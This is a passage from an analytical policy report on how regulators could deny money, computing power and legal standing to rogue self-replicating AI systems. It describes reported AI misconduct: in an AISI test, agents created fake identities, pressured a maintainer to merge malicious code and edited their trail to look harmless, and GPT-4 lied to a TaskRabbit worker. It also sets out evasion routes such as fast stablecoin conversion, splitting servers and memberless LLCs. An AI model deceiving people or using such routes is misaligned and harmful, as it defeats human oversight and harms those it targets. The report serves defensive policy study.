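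An agent with ordinary work has done much worse. *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, a funding application on Manifund, comes from someone in Poland who gave an agent a server and a wallet holding 21.50 USDC, a dollar stablecoin, in August 2026. Over the next month the agent earned $1.11, while the server cost about $10 a day. The applicant calls this 125 times too little, but a month of server costs at that rate is about $300, or 270 times the earnings.

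The agent never found a customer, though the quality of its work was apparently not the reason. It entered 50 competitions for paid tasks, won first place twice, and had no entry rejected outright. The applicant then counted the offers on x402, a payment system in which a website answers a request with a price and the agent pays and asks again. The count found 15,155 listings but only about $32,000 of sales in 30 days, 68% of them from a single gift-card service. Even a rogue system that captured all of these sales could run only about 22 copies of itself at $48 a day each. These figures are the applicant's own, and the applicant admits that a better agent might have earned more.

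The number of agents registered under ERC-8004 is a poor guide to this economy. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that 53% of the identities registered on Ethereum lacked even a link to a description of the agent.

Another agent, sami, runs in Tokyo. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* relays a claim from X that researchers gave six agents $600 each and walked away, and that only sami survived, by finding work. Posts on sami's own blog contradict the claim that it supported itself. The title of one, *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned*, gives the result, and *What $15 a day buys you* explains that someone else chose the budget. Sami also had instructions from its owner, who gave it access to an account on the coding site GitHub and told it to "go make money", according to *I'm an AI Agent Who Submitted 4 Bounty PRs in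 One Night*.

Even the $2,370 figure is doubtful. It is exactly 79 days at $30 a day, but the earlier post reports 58 days at $15. If the budget doubled on day 59, the total would be $1,500. In either case, a human paid nearly all the costs.

Rau1CS's GitHub copy of *Automaton*, an open-source project, describes it as the first AI that can earn its own existence "without needing a human". But according to a post on the site of the exchange OKX, Automaton's agents get both their language models and their payment system through Conway Cloud, a closed service run by one company. If so, that company could cut off all the agents' access to both.

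The best test of a server fleet that pays its own rent is *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026), which used no language model. The software shares freely licensed videos, holds bitcoin, and decides every twelve hours whether to renew its server or pay for another. Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real code against simulations of the Bitcoin network and a server market. Starting with €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, it kept between 40 and 80 servers running for 510 days, adding 268 and losing 190 over that time.

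So it isn't technically difficult for an agent with an income to survive without an operator, but here the researchers supplied the income. A human also started the first server, and the developers could have stopped the whole fleet with one edit to their code, because every server checked it once a minute and installed any change.

In *Asking agents to make money to survive*, Chopra told two language-model agents to earn bitcoin or "die", and had another model imitate the internet for them. Neither earned anything. One refused to cheat, while the other invented a name, birth date and address when a website asked for its real identity. There were only two runs, and both agents suspected they were in a simulation, so the results are weak evidence of what agents would do with real websites and real money.

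### Exchanges and stablecoin issuers

A rogue system that earned cryptocurrency would often need to turn it into ordinary money. Exchanges in the US and the EU have to identify their customers, much as banks do. In the EU, if a customer moves more than €1,000 between an exchange and their self-custodied wallet, the exchange must also check that the customer controls the wallet. Marino and Juels point out that some exchanges enforce their checks badly and others operate from countries with no such rules. A system could also pay a money mule who has a verified account to convert the cryptocurrency.

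Stablecoin issuers can also intervene, even when the money never reaches an exchange. Circle, which issues USDC, and Tether, which issues USDT, can each block an address so that the tokens there can't move. An agent that holds its own key can therefore still lose the use of its money. Allen and colleagues note that payments through x402 and similar systems are overwhelmingly in stablecoins.

Tether froze about $3.3 billion of tokens from 2023 to 2025, while Circle froze about $109 million, according to AMLBot, a firm that traces cryptocurrency. Tether often acts on requests from police, whereas Circle generally waits for a legal order. Waiting protects innocent holders from mistaken freezes, but it also gives a thief longer to swap the tokens for something else.

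The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025 and takes effect by 18 January 2027, requires stablecoin issuers to be technically able to block, freeze or destroy tokens and to obey lawful orders to do so. A foreign issuer that ignores such orders can lose access to American exchanges. The Act also places issuers, like banks, under the Bank Secrecy Act.

A freeze order has to identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity, so investigators must first find the rogue system's addresses. The system can create new addresses for free. It can also exchange its stablecoins for bitcoin, or for a token such as DAI that has no function for blocking an address. A freeze works only if it comes before that exchange, so a program that converts its income every few minutes would leave very little to freeze.

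### Tornado Cash and code that nobody owns

Governments can also put addresses on a sanctions list. The US Treasury first did this in November 2018, with two bitcoin addresses it connected to ransomware. Payments from a listed address still go through on the ledger, but Americans may not deal with the address, and exchanges elsewhere usually avoid it too.

In August 2022 the Treasury tried the same approach on software. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that pools many people's deposits so that observers can't easily match them with withdrawals. The Treasury said that North Korean hackers had laundered more than $455 million through it, and banned Americans from using it. Circle promptly froze about $75,000 of USDC at the listed addresses. Nobody could freeze the contracts, because in 2020 the developers had given up the power to change them. The contracts kept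 running, although far fewer people used them.

Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour. The law lets the president block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. The court held that the unchangeable contracts weren't property, because nobody could own them or stop others from using them. It left Congress to fix any gap in the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

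The Tornado Cash ruling would protect very little of what a rogue AI system is likely to have. Whoever has the key to a self-custodied wallet can keep everyone else out, so the coins in it are property, unlike the Tornado Cash contracts. A harder problem is that sanctions require a foreign person or country with an interest in the coins, and an AI system is neither. The Treasury could probably sanction a wallet that a foreign accomplice shared, but it is less clear what it could do if only the AI system had the key. If the money came from crime, prosecutors could instead bring a forfeiture case against the money itself, which doesn't require a defendant, but winning wouldn't give them the key.

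Prosecutors had more success against Tornado Cash's developers. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. As Allen and colleagues describe it, the American case depended on keeping a service running rather than on writing its code. They ask who the operator would be if an AI agent paid for, launched and ran such a service. Prosecutors could pursue a human who gave the order, but if nobody did, they may have no one to charge.

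### How much income is left

Exchanges and issuers reduce a rogue system's income in different ways. Suppose that issuers freeze a share *f* of its earnings *e*, that it has to convert a share *q* of the rest into ordinary money, and that middlemen keep a share *h* of whatever it converts. Its usable income is then

u = e(1 − f)(1 − qh)

The copy in the growth example earns $72 a day, pays $48 a day for computing power and needs $240 to set up another copy. Here, *f* is 5%, close to the share of Bybit's money that companies froze, and *h* is 30%, an invented figure.

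| How the system buys computing power | Usable income per day | Daily growth before removals |
|---|---|---|
| Converts everything to ordinary money | $47.88 | None: it can't quite pay its rent |
| Converts half | $58.14 | 4.2% |
| Pays sellers directly in cryptocurrency | $68.40 | 8.5% |
| Pays directly, but those sellers charge 40% more | $68.40 | 0.5% |

With no controls, the population would grow by 10% a day. Controls on conversion would therefore stop this system if it needed ordinary money for everything, but would have no effect if it needed none. In that case only freezing could stop it, and issuers would have to freeze a third of the system's income before it could spend it. Nothing in the Bybit case suggests that they could, particularly if the system was paid in bitcoin.

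Some services that sell access to language models already accept cryptocurrency, as Qu and colleagues note, and so do some companies that rent out servers without asking for identification. But sellers that take stablecoins have reason to be careful, because the issuer can freeze the tokens after the sellers receive them. And if only a few sellers will deal with anonymous customers, they can charge more. In the example, a 40% higher price slows growth far more than freezing does.

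## Computing power: rented, bought and hijacked

A rogue AI system can get computing power by renting it from a cloud company, by buying processors and having someone plug them in, or by taking over other people's machines. Identity checks can stop a rental, and controls on sales and shipments can stop a purchase. Neither prevents hijacking, and the defence against that is to make devices harder to break into.

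A system with money would probably rent computing power if it could. Renting takes minutes and requires no building or electrician, and the system can go elsewhere if a provider closes its account. But the provider keeps the machine and can switch it off.

### How many agents fit on a server

The number of agents a processor can run depends mostly on its memory, which has to hold the model's parameters and the working memory each agent uses to keep track of its task. Agents on the same machine can share one set of parameters, so a second agent needs only its own working memory.

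Take a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, a common choice for new data centres in 2025. It has 1,440 gigabytes of memory. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model whose hacking ability CAISI compared to that of Claude Opus 4.6, has 744 billion parameters. Compressed to one byte each, they take up 744 gigabytes. If overheads use a fifteenth of the memory (96 gigabytes) and each agent needs 4 gigabytes, the server can run

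(1,440 − 744 − 96) / 4 = 150 agents

at the same time. To produce one token for every agent, the server has to read nearly all the parameters and all the working memory, or 1,344 gigabytes. It can read about 64,000 gigabytes a second, so each agent gets at most 48 tokens a second. If the real speed is half of that, each agent produces about two million tokens a day, whereas Anthropic's fifteen television boxes produced about 34,000 a day between them.

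The same method gives estimates for other hardware and for Qwen3.6-27B, the small model that copied itself in a third of its attempts in Palisade's tests.

| Hardware | Agents running GLM-5.2 | Agents running Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| One server with eight B200s | 150 | 280 |
| 41 such servers | 6,150 | 11,480 |
| 10,000 H100s, the scale METR took as dangerous | about 70,000 | about 110,000 |

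The 4 gigabytes is an assumption. An agent on a long task might need 16, which would cut these numbers to roughly a quarter.

Sharing a server makes each agent much cheaper to run. At an assumed price of $4 an hour for each B200, the server costs $768 a day, or $5.12 for each of its 150 agents. The earlier growth example used $48 a day per agent because each had its own processor. In the cryptocurrency example, a 40% surcharge on anonymous customers nearly stopped the population from growing. With shared servers, the same surcharge would add only about $2 a day per agent and reduce daily growth from 26.4% to 25.5%. This assumes that every agent still earns $72 a day, which is doubtful when 150 of them compete for the same customers or victims. Sharing also makes the agents easier to remove, because closing one account stops all 150.

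Instead of renting processors, a system can also pay a company for access to a model. Qu and colleagues cite a reported running cost of about $1 an hour for MiniMax M2.5, a 2026 model, in some configurations. That is about $24 a day, more than renting a share of a server but far less than renting a whole one. However, the company running the model can usually see what the system sends it, and can cut the system off.

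### Checking who rents

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud companies check their customers' identities, as banks do. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to do this before renting out advanced AI processors.

Under the proposal, a provider would ask a corporate customer for proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the names, home addresses and government ID numbers of the people who ultimately own or control it. The provider would check these against official registries and ask what the computing power was for. It would then watch for changes in how the customer used that computing power, and could cut off a customer that wouldn't explain where its money came from. A rogue system would have as much trouble answering these questions as it would answering a bank's.

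Egan and Heim were mainly worried about companies and foreign militaries developing dangerous models, but in a footnote they mention an AI that seeks more computing power to replicate. They say providers should make sure whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity.

However, their checks would apply only to customers who use about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4, which outside estimates put at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A server with eight B200s can do about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ eight-bit operations a second, so it would take nearly 18 years at full speed to reach the threshold. During that time, it could run 150 agents without its provider having to ask who was renting it.

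A training threshold measures the total computation used to train a model. A rogue system that runs copies of a finished model doesn't need to repeat that training, so the threshold wouldn't catch it. Egan and Heim say they left computing power used for running models out of their proposal, which was reasonable for their purpose because it kept the burden on a handful of large customers. One of their suggested warning signs is usage that looks like training from a customer that had said it would only run models. That sign would also miss this kind of rogue system, because its usage would look like that of any company with a chatbot.

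A system could stay under even a lower threshold by dividing its servers among several cloud companies, much as criminals have long divided cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 at which American banks must report them. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch this, though they note that US competition law may restrict it. It is also hard to verify what a customer is doing, because some providers sell services that hide the customer's data even from the provider.

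The history of banking also suggests that a duty to check customers needs to be enforced with penalties. According to Egan and Heim, American banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports.

### The American rules

In January 2024, BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. Rapa and Evans (2024) explain in *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule* that the aim was to stop foreign actors from using American cloud services for hacking and other malicious cyber activity. Providers would have collected each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and internet addresses.

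This would have been more useful against rogue systems than Egan and Heim's version, because the identity check applied to any amount of computing power. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that providers would also have had to report transactions with foreigners that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. The main gap was that the rule covered only foreigners, so a rogue system could have claimed to be an American customer. Whether that worked would have depended on how carefully the provider checked the claim.

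The proposal seems to have stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as not yet enacted, based on a copy from March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports in January 2025. The identity checks rest on an order he signed in 2021, so the department could still finalize that part.

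The United States has since adopted a different rule on rented computing power, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they can't legally buy. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre gives companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than a set amount of computing power.

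The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that it takes 758 H100s or 334 B200s to exceed the limit. So 41 eight-processor B200 servers, with 328 processors, fall just below it and, by the estimate above, could run about 6,000 agents on GLM-5.2. The unit is a poor guide to how many agents a chip can run, because it ignores memory. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has about 15% of an H100's rating but more and faster memory.

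Most rogue systems would fall outside the rule whatever the limit. A shell company in Delaware or Ireland isn't based in an embargoed country, and the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States.

It may still help indirectly. A seller must collect information on how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them, and treat a refusal as a warning sign. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS expects sellers to keep these records. Foreign data centres that want new American chips therefore have a strong reason to identify their customers. A government could use the same pressure against rogue systems by requiring data centres to check that every customer, wherever it is based, has an accountable owner.

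The rule's legal basis is less secure than its wording suggests. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not subject to export controls. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it.

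A rule aimed at rogue systems would need to cover domestic customers and start at a much lower level. It could require a quick check for one processor and full proof of ownership for a whole server. Students and small firms could rent a processor for an afternoon without much trouble. If cloud companies compared their records, a system that tried to assemble 328 processors one at a time would need 328 identities. Some large providers already make new customers ask permission before renting powerful processors, which also limits fraud and surprise bills. The extra burden might therefore be modest.

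### Renting from strangers

Some online markets let owners, from small data centres to people with gaming computers, rent out processors they aren't using. Akash, for example, matches owners and renters through a blockchain, and a renter can pay from a cryptocurrency wallet. Nobody checks who the renter is if neither the market nor the owner requires identification.

These markets suit small models better than large ones. Gaming cards typically have up to 32 gigabytes of memory, so GLM-5.2 would have to run across dozens of them. Home internet connections are far slower than the links inside a server, and any owner might switch off their computer mid-task. But a rogue system could run a large model by renting servers from markets that also list data-centre hardware.

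Governments could require whoever runs a market's website to identify renters. This wouldn't be enough if renters could deal directly with smart contracts that nobody controls, a problem the US Treasury faced with Tornado Cash. The owners of the processors are easier to reach, because they have physical machines, electricity bills and usually bank accounts. A law could require them to check who rents from them, as landlords must do with tenants in some countries. Such a law would be practical to enforce against a data centre with 500 processors, but much less so against 500 people with one each.

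The total capacity of the markets without identity checks matters a great deal. If they had 1,000 data-centre processors between them, a rogue population could use them to survive but couldn't get near METR's threshold. If they had 50,000, checks at the large cloud companies would achieve much less. A regular count of the processors available without identification would be cheap and very useful to regulators.

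### Buying chips

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's parent company is American. But in January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS began reviewing certain sales to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. In March the government dropped a draft rule that would have required its approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

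Export controls on chips depend on which country a chip goes to and where the buyer is based. A rogue system can operate from any country, so it has no reason to choose one where chips are hard to get. It could use a shell company in Texas to order servers from a local dealer without an export licence, or to buy them second-hand.

A large purchase is still difficult to hide. A server with eight B200s can draw about 14 kilowatts, as much as several electric ovens, so it needs suitable wiring and cooling. Somebody also has to receive, install and repair it. Dealers could ask large buyers who owns their company and where the machines will go. This would be a small burden on companies already spending hundreds of thousands of dollars.

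Smaller purchases are easy. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory, at $1,999 in 2025. Qwen3.6-27B takes up 13.5 gigabytes if its parameters are compressed to half a byte each, which makes it somewhat less capable. That leaves room on the card for about four agents, by the same arithmetic as before. No government is likely to demand a passport from everyone who buys a gaming card, and such a rule would do little about the cards that people already own.

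Smuggling cases show that determined buyers can get around even strict chip controls. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that American prosecutors have charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals of more than $100 million each. To build a similar network, a rogue AI would have to recruit many people, any of whom could report it. The Senate's bill would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their information leads to, and governments could offer similar rewards for reporting a customer that turns out to be a rogue AI.

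### Chips that report where they are

Location verification could make a smuggled chip easier to notice. In one version, a computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times its reply, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look nearer without getting hold of the key or putting the key in another device.

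The Chip Security Act would require some way to tell whether chips sent abroad have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, but the committee's version did not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Periodic inspections could be enough to meet the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and short-notice visits would largely solve the problem.

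The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the company will require smaller AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are.

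According to Eastland's sources, congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to put the bill into the annual defence legislation, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips. Congress had not yet passed the defence legislation, though it has done so every year for half a century. Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department would then have up to a year to impose the requirement.

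Location verification would help only a little against a rogue system. It shows where a chip is but not who is renting it or what it is running, so a server in Frankfurt would pass the check even with a rogue system on it. It could help investigators find chips that a shell company had bought and moved. But the bill covers exported chips, and a rogue system could use chips that never leave the United States.

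### Other people's machines

Device security laws can reduce the number of easily hijacked computers, which lowers *r*, the number of machines each copy takes over per day.

Since 29 April 2024, companies selling internet-connected consumer products in the UK may not ship them all with the same default password, the weakness that the Mirai botnet used. They must also provide a way to report security flaws and say how long they will supply security updates. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The law sets no minimum period for updates, so a company can comply by promising a very short one. It also excludes most laptops and desktop computers, which are much better at running AI models than devices such as smart doorbells. If someone orders an unbranded television box directly from an overseas seller, there may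 be no British company to fine.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that connects to a network or another device. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting within 24 hours of learning about it. From 11 December 2027, when most other duties start, they must design products securely and fix flaws for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for a shorter time. Where appropriate, security updates must install automatically unless the owner opts out. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide revenue.

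The reporting duty also covers products already on the market, but the design rules generally apply only to new products and to old ones that someone substantially modifies. If every device lasted eight years and sales were steady, three-quarters of the devices in people's homes would still predate the main rules in December 2029, two years after those rules start. Many of these older devices would no longer get updates, and their manufacturers might no longer exist. Owners have little reason to replace a device that still works, particularly if an intruder uses it without slowing it down much.

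In January 2024, the US Justice Department disclosed that Chinese state hackers had been using a botnet of hundreds of routers in the United States. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that were vulnerable because they no longer received security updates.

More secure household devices would do more to stop a rogue system from hiding its traffic than to deny it serious computing power, since Anthropic estimated that even a botnet the size of Kimwolf would have at most the power of about 40 H100s. A thief who used a stolen cloud account to rent five eight-processor H100 servers would have as much computing power as that whole botnet. Identity checks don't help here, so providers need other safeguards, such as spending limits and a second confirmation before an account suddenly orders expensive processors. The customer also gets the bill, which makes this kind of theft easier to notice than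 a hijacked television box.

### Will the models become too small to control?

Egan and Heim make a good case for acting on computing power, the one resource that a rogue system can't do without. Providers already measure it to bill customers and can suspend access at any time, and a few large companies supply much of it.

The main objection is that capable models keep getting smaller. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025) that a single top gaming graphics card could run open-weight models about as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. A newer, smaller Qwen model also beat an older one in Palisade's copying tests. If this continues, people will be able to run increasingly capable agents on hardware that no cloud company controls.

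Epoch's estimate relies on benchmarks, and small models may do worse at tasks that take days than their scores suggest. In Anthropic's tests, small models needed GLM-5.2 to direct them. Defenders will also have newer models than the ones that fit on a gaming card. But those advantages may not matter if the victim of a fraud has no defences. A small model can be dangerous without matching the best ones if it earns more than it costs to run.

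As models shrink, large computers also become more useful, because each one can run more agents. A rogue system would still need thousands of gaming cards, or a smaller number of data-centre processors, to run tens of thousands of agents. Controls on computing power are therefore much better at keeping the number of rogue agents small than at preventing them from existing at all.

How long this remains true depends on the smallest model that can support itself. Every six months, researchers could test models of different sizes in a realistic simulated economy and record the least memory an agent needs to earn its running costs, get past ordinary security and set up a working copy. If that figure stayed above several hundred gigabytes, identity checks at cloud companies would cover much of the hardware that a rogue system could use. If it fell below 32 gigabytes, those checks could still slow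 the system's growth, but they couldn't stop it from surviving on gaming computers.

The test should also measure how much more a population of agents earns as it grows. If earnings rise roughly in line with the number of agents, each server that a provider refuses them reduces what they can earn. Denying them data centres achieves less if 10,000 agents on small models compete for the same opportunities and so earn little more than 100 would.

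## Legal standing, companies and human helpers

A rogue system on a gaming computer can hold cryptocurrency and run for a long time, but it can't sign a lease or sue a supplier that cheats it. To do these things, it needs legal personhood (the capacity to have legal rights and duties) or a company or human that already has it.

Legal personhood does not depend on consciousness, since corporations have it. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), the law professor Shawn Bayern deliberately uses a minimal definition of it as enough legal recognition to perform basic legal functions, such as owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued. An owner can ask a court to order the return of taken property, and a party to a contract can claim damages if the other side takes the money and doesn't deliver.

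Without personhood, a rogue system loses these protections, but it keeps whatever it physically controls. It can still spend the cryptocurrency in a wallet if it alone holds the key, and a rented server keeps running while someone pays the bill. But if the cloud company closes the account and keeps the deposit, the system has no legal recourse. This makes it easy to cheat, though that is probably a small disadvantage. The system can avoid it by acting through a company, which can own the servers and sue in its own name.

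### Laws against AI personhood

By June 2026, at least nine American state legislatures had introduced bills or passed laws denying AI systems personhood, consciousness or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho passed its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. Bills were pending in Missouri, Ohio, South Carolina, Tennessee and Washington.

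SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that laws in force in Idaho, Utah and North Dakota prevent any government entity from recognising an AI as a legal person.

Ohio's House Bill 469 would go much further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from marrying, owning property, holding a leadership position in a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The bill was still in a House committee in spring 2026. Fox News reports that Missouri's H.B. 1462 contained similar bans on owning property and holding corporate roles.

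The Ohio bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to stop people from blaming their software. Courts should say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind," he told Route Fifty in *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). This rule is sensible when someone releases an agent and then disclaims responsibility for what it does, but it is less useful when nobody can find that person.

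The ban on leadership positions would do little against a rogue system that hides. The system could put a human's name on the forms and tell that person what to sign. Delaware already requires the directors of a corporation to be human, and British companies need at least one human director, but neither rule prevents a director from taking instructions from someone else. The property ban might help a little more, because an AI couldn't go to court to contest the seizure of its money, although a company that held the money could contest it.

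The Regulatory Review criticizes these laws as premature and as permanently closing the question of personhood, but a legislature can repeal its own laws. The practical problem for resource denial is that a ban on AI personhood leaves company law unchanged.

### A company with no people in it

Bayern argues that American law already lets software run a company that has no human owners. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a common type of business whose owners, called members, can set most of its internal rules in a private operating agreement.

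A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder then adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to follow the decisions of a particular software system, transfers the system's hardware and intellectual property to the company, and leaves. If the company continues to exist without members, it can own servers and sign contracts on the software's instructions, and nobody inside the company can overrule them.

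The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects to the last step. According to Bayern, Scherer argues that courts wouldn't let an LLC continue after its only member had left, because the legislators who wrote these laws never intended that.

In Bayern's workaround, the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company now has a member, but no human belongs to either. Alternatively, the operating agreement could keep human members but make it practically impossible for them to change anything. In a 2019 post on Oxford's law faculty blog, Bayern asks what the difference is between an LLC with no members and one with thousands who can act only unanimously.

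One permissive state could be enough, because American courts generally judge a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed. Ohio would therefore probably have to accept the internal arrangements of an LLC formed in a state that allowed this.

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepted much of this legal analysis and found it alarming. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argues that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. A company would also give the software an identity, so it could trade and build up wealth without revealing what it was. LoPucki adds that American governments can't determine who controls the companies they charter, and that competition between states for company registrations makes the problem very hard for any one state to fix.

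The claim about crime is plausible because prison doesn't deter software. But a criminal company still needs customers, suppliers and usually a bank, and Bayern's method doesn't exempt it from outside regulation. A state can dissolve the company for breaking the rules. If the company doesn't respond to a lawsuit, it can lose by default, so the software would have to detect when to hire a lawyer.

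The dispute between Bayern and Scherer has limited practical importance for a rogue system, because its company could trade until a court examined it and ruled it invalid. The system could also lie about having a human member. Bayern himself notes that organisers could get similar results by defying the law, which is extremely difficult to detect.

*Mal-Who?* (Schnader, 2021) proposes an AI registry and mandatory human oversight of any legal entity that an AI system runs without human members. States could go further and require every company to have a named human who can dissolve it. This rule would place little burden on honest businesses but would force a rogue system to recruit a person or fabricate an identity.

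### Who is behind the company

Such a rule works only if someone checks the name. The US Corporate Transparency Act was supposed to help by requiring most small companies, from January 2024, to tell FinCEN who owned at least a quarter of them or had substantial control over them. They had to give each person's name, date of birth, address and a number from an identity document. FinCEN expected more than 32 million companies to report.

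Lawsuits interrupted the scheme several times, and then in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a state still have to report, and they don't have to name their American owners. A rogue system can therefore avoid reporting by forming its company in Delaware.

American banks still ask who runs a company before opening its account, and an LLC with no people cannot name anyone. But a company that pays its bills in cryptocurrency may avoid this check by never opening a bank account.

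Britain checks people's identities earlier. Since November 2025, new company directors and the people who ultimately control companies have had to verify their identity with Companies House, the national register. Existing directors and controllers got a year to comply. A rogue system can still use a willing front person, who would pass the check without lying. But investigators would still get a name from the register, and if the same person fronted 300 companies, finding one would lead them to the other 299. In the growth condition, this raises both *s*, the share of copies removed, and the cost of setting up new copies.

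### Hired helpers

A rogue system that can pay people, such as money mules, can get their help without winning them over to its goals. In 2023, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described a test in which the model, with researchers' help, messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

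Larger jobs leave more traces. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, kept laptops at home for North Korean IT workers posing as Americans. The scheme got them work at more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million. In July 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. A rogue system could use someone like her to receive parcels, keep machines plugged in and attend occasional meetings.

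Chapman's case also shows the weakness of relying on hired helpers. Employers had sent laptops to a physical address, which gave investigators a place to search, and Chapman had a strong reason to cooperate once they arrived. Job sites could make such helpers harder to hire by verifying the people who post work as carefully as the people who do it.

### The agent and the software maintainer

In July 2026, AI agents taking a test tried to deceive people who had no part in it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which the institute tested seven models on two simulated networks. In each run, an agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data.

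AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These rates aren't reliable for comparing the models, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

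In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Agents also sent messages and files to other people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

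AISI's monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. The institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm.

The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Mistakes in some of the task instructions led an agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to contact strangers. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI doesn't know how far the agents understood that the people were real.

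The agents wanted help with a test, and nothing in AISI's account suggests that they were after money or a lasting organisation. The same methods would suit a system that wanted those things. The agent could easily create several supporters because the site didn't require proof that each account belonged to a different person. The maintainer's judgement stopped it, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

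### How persuasive is AI?

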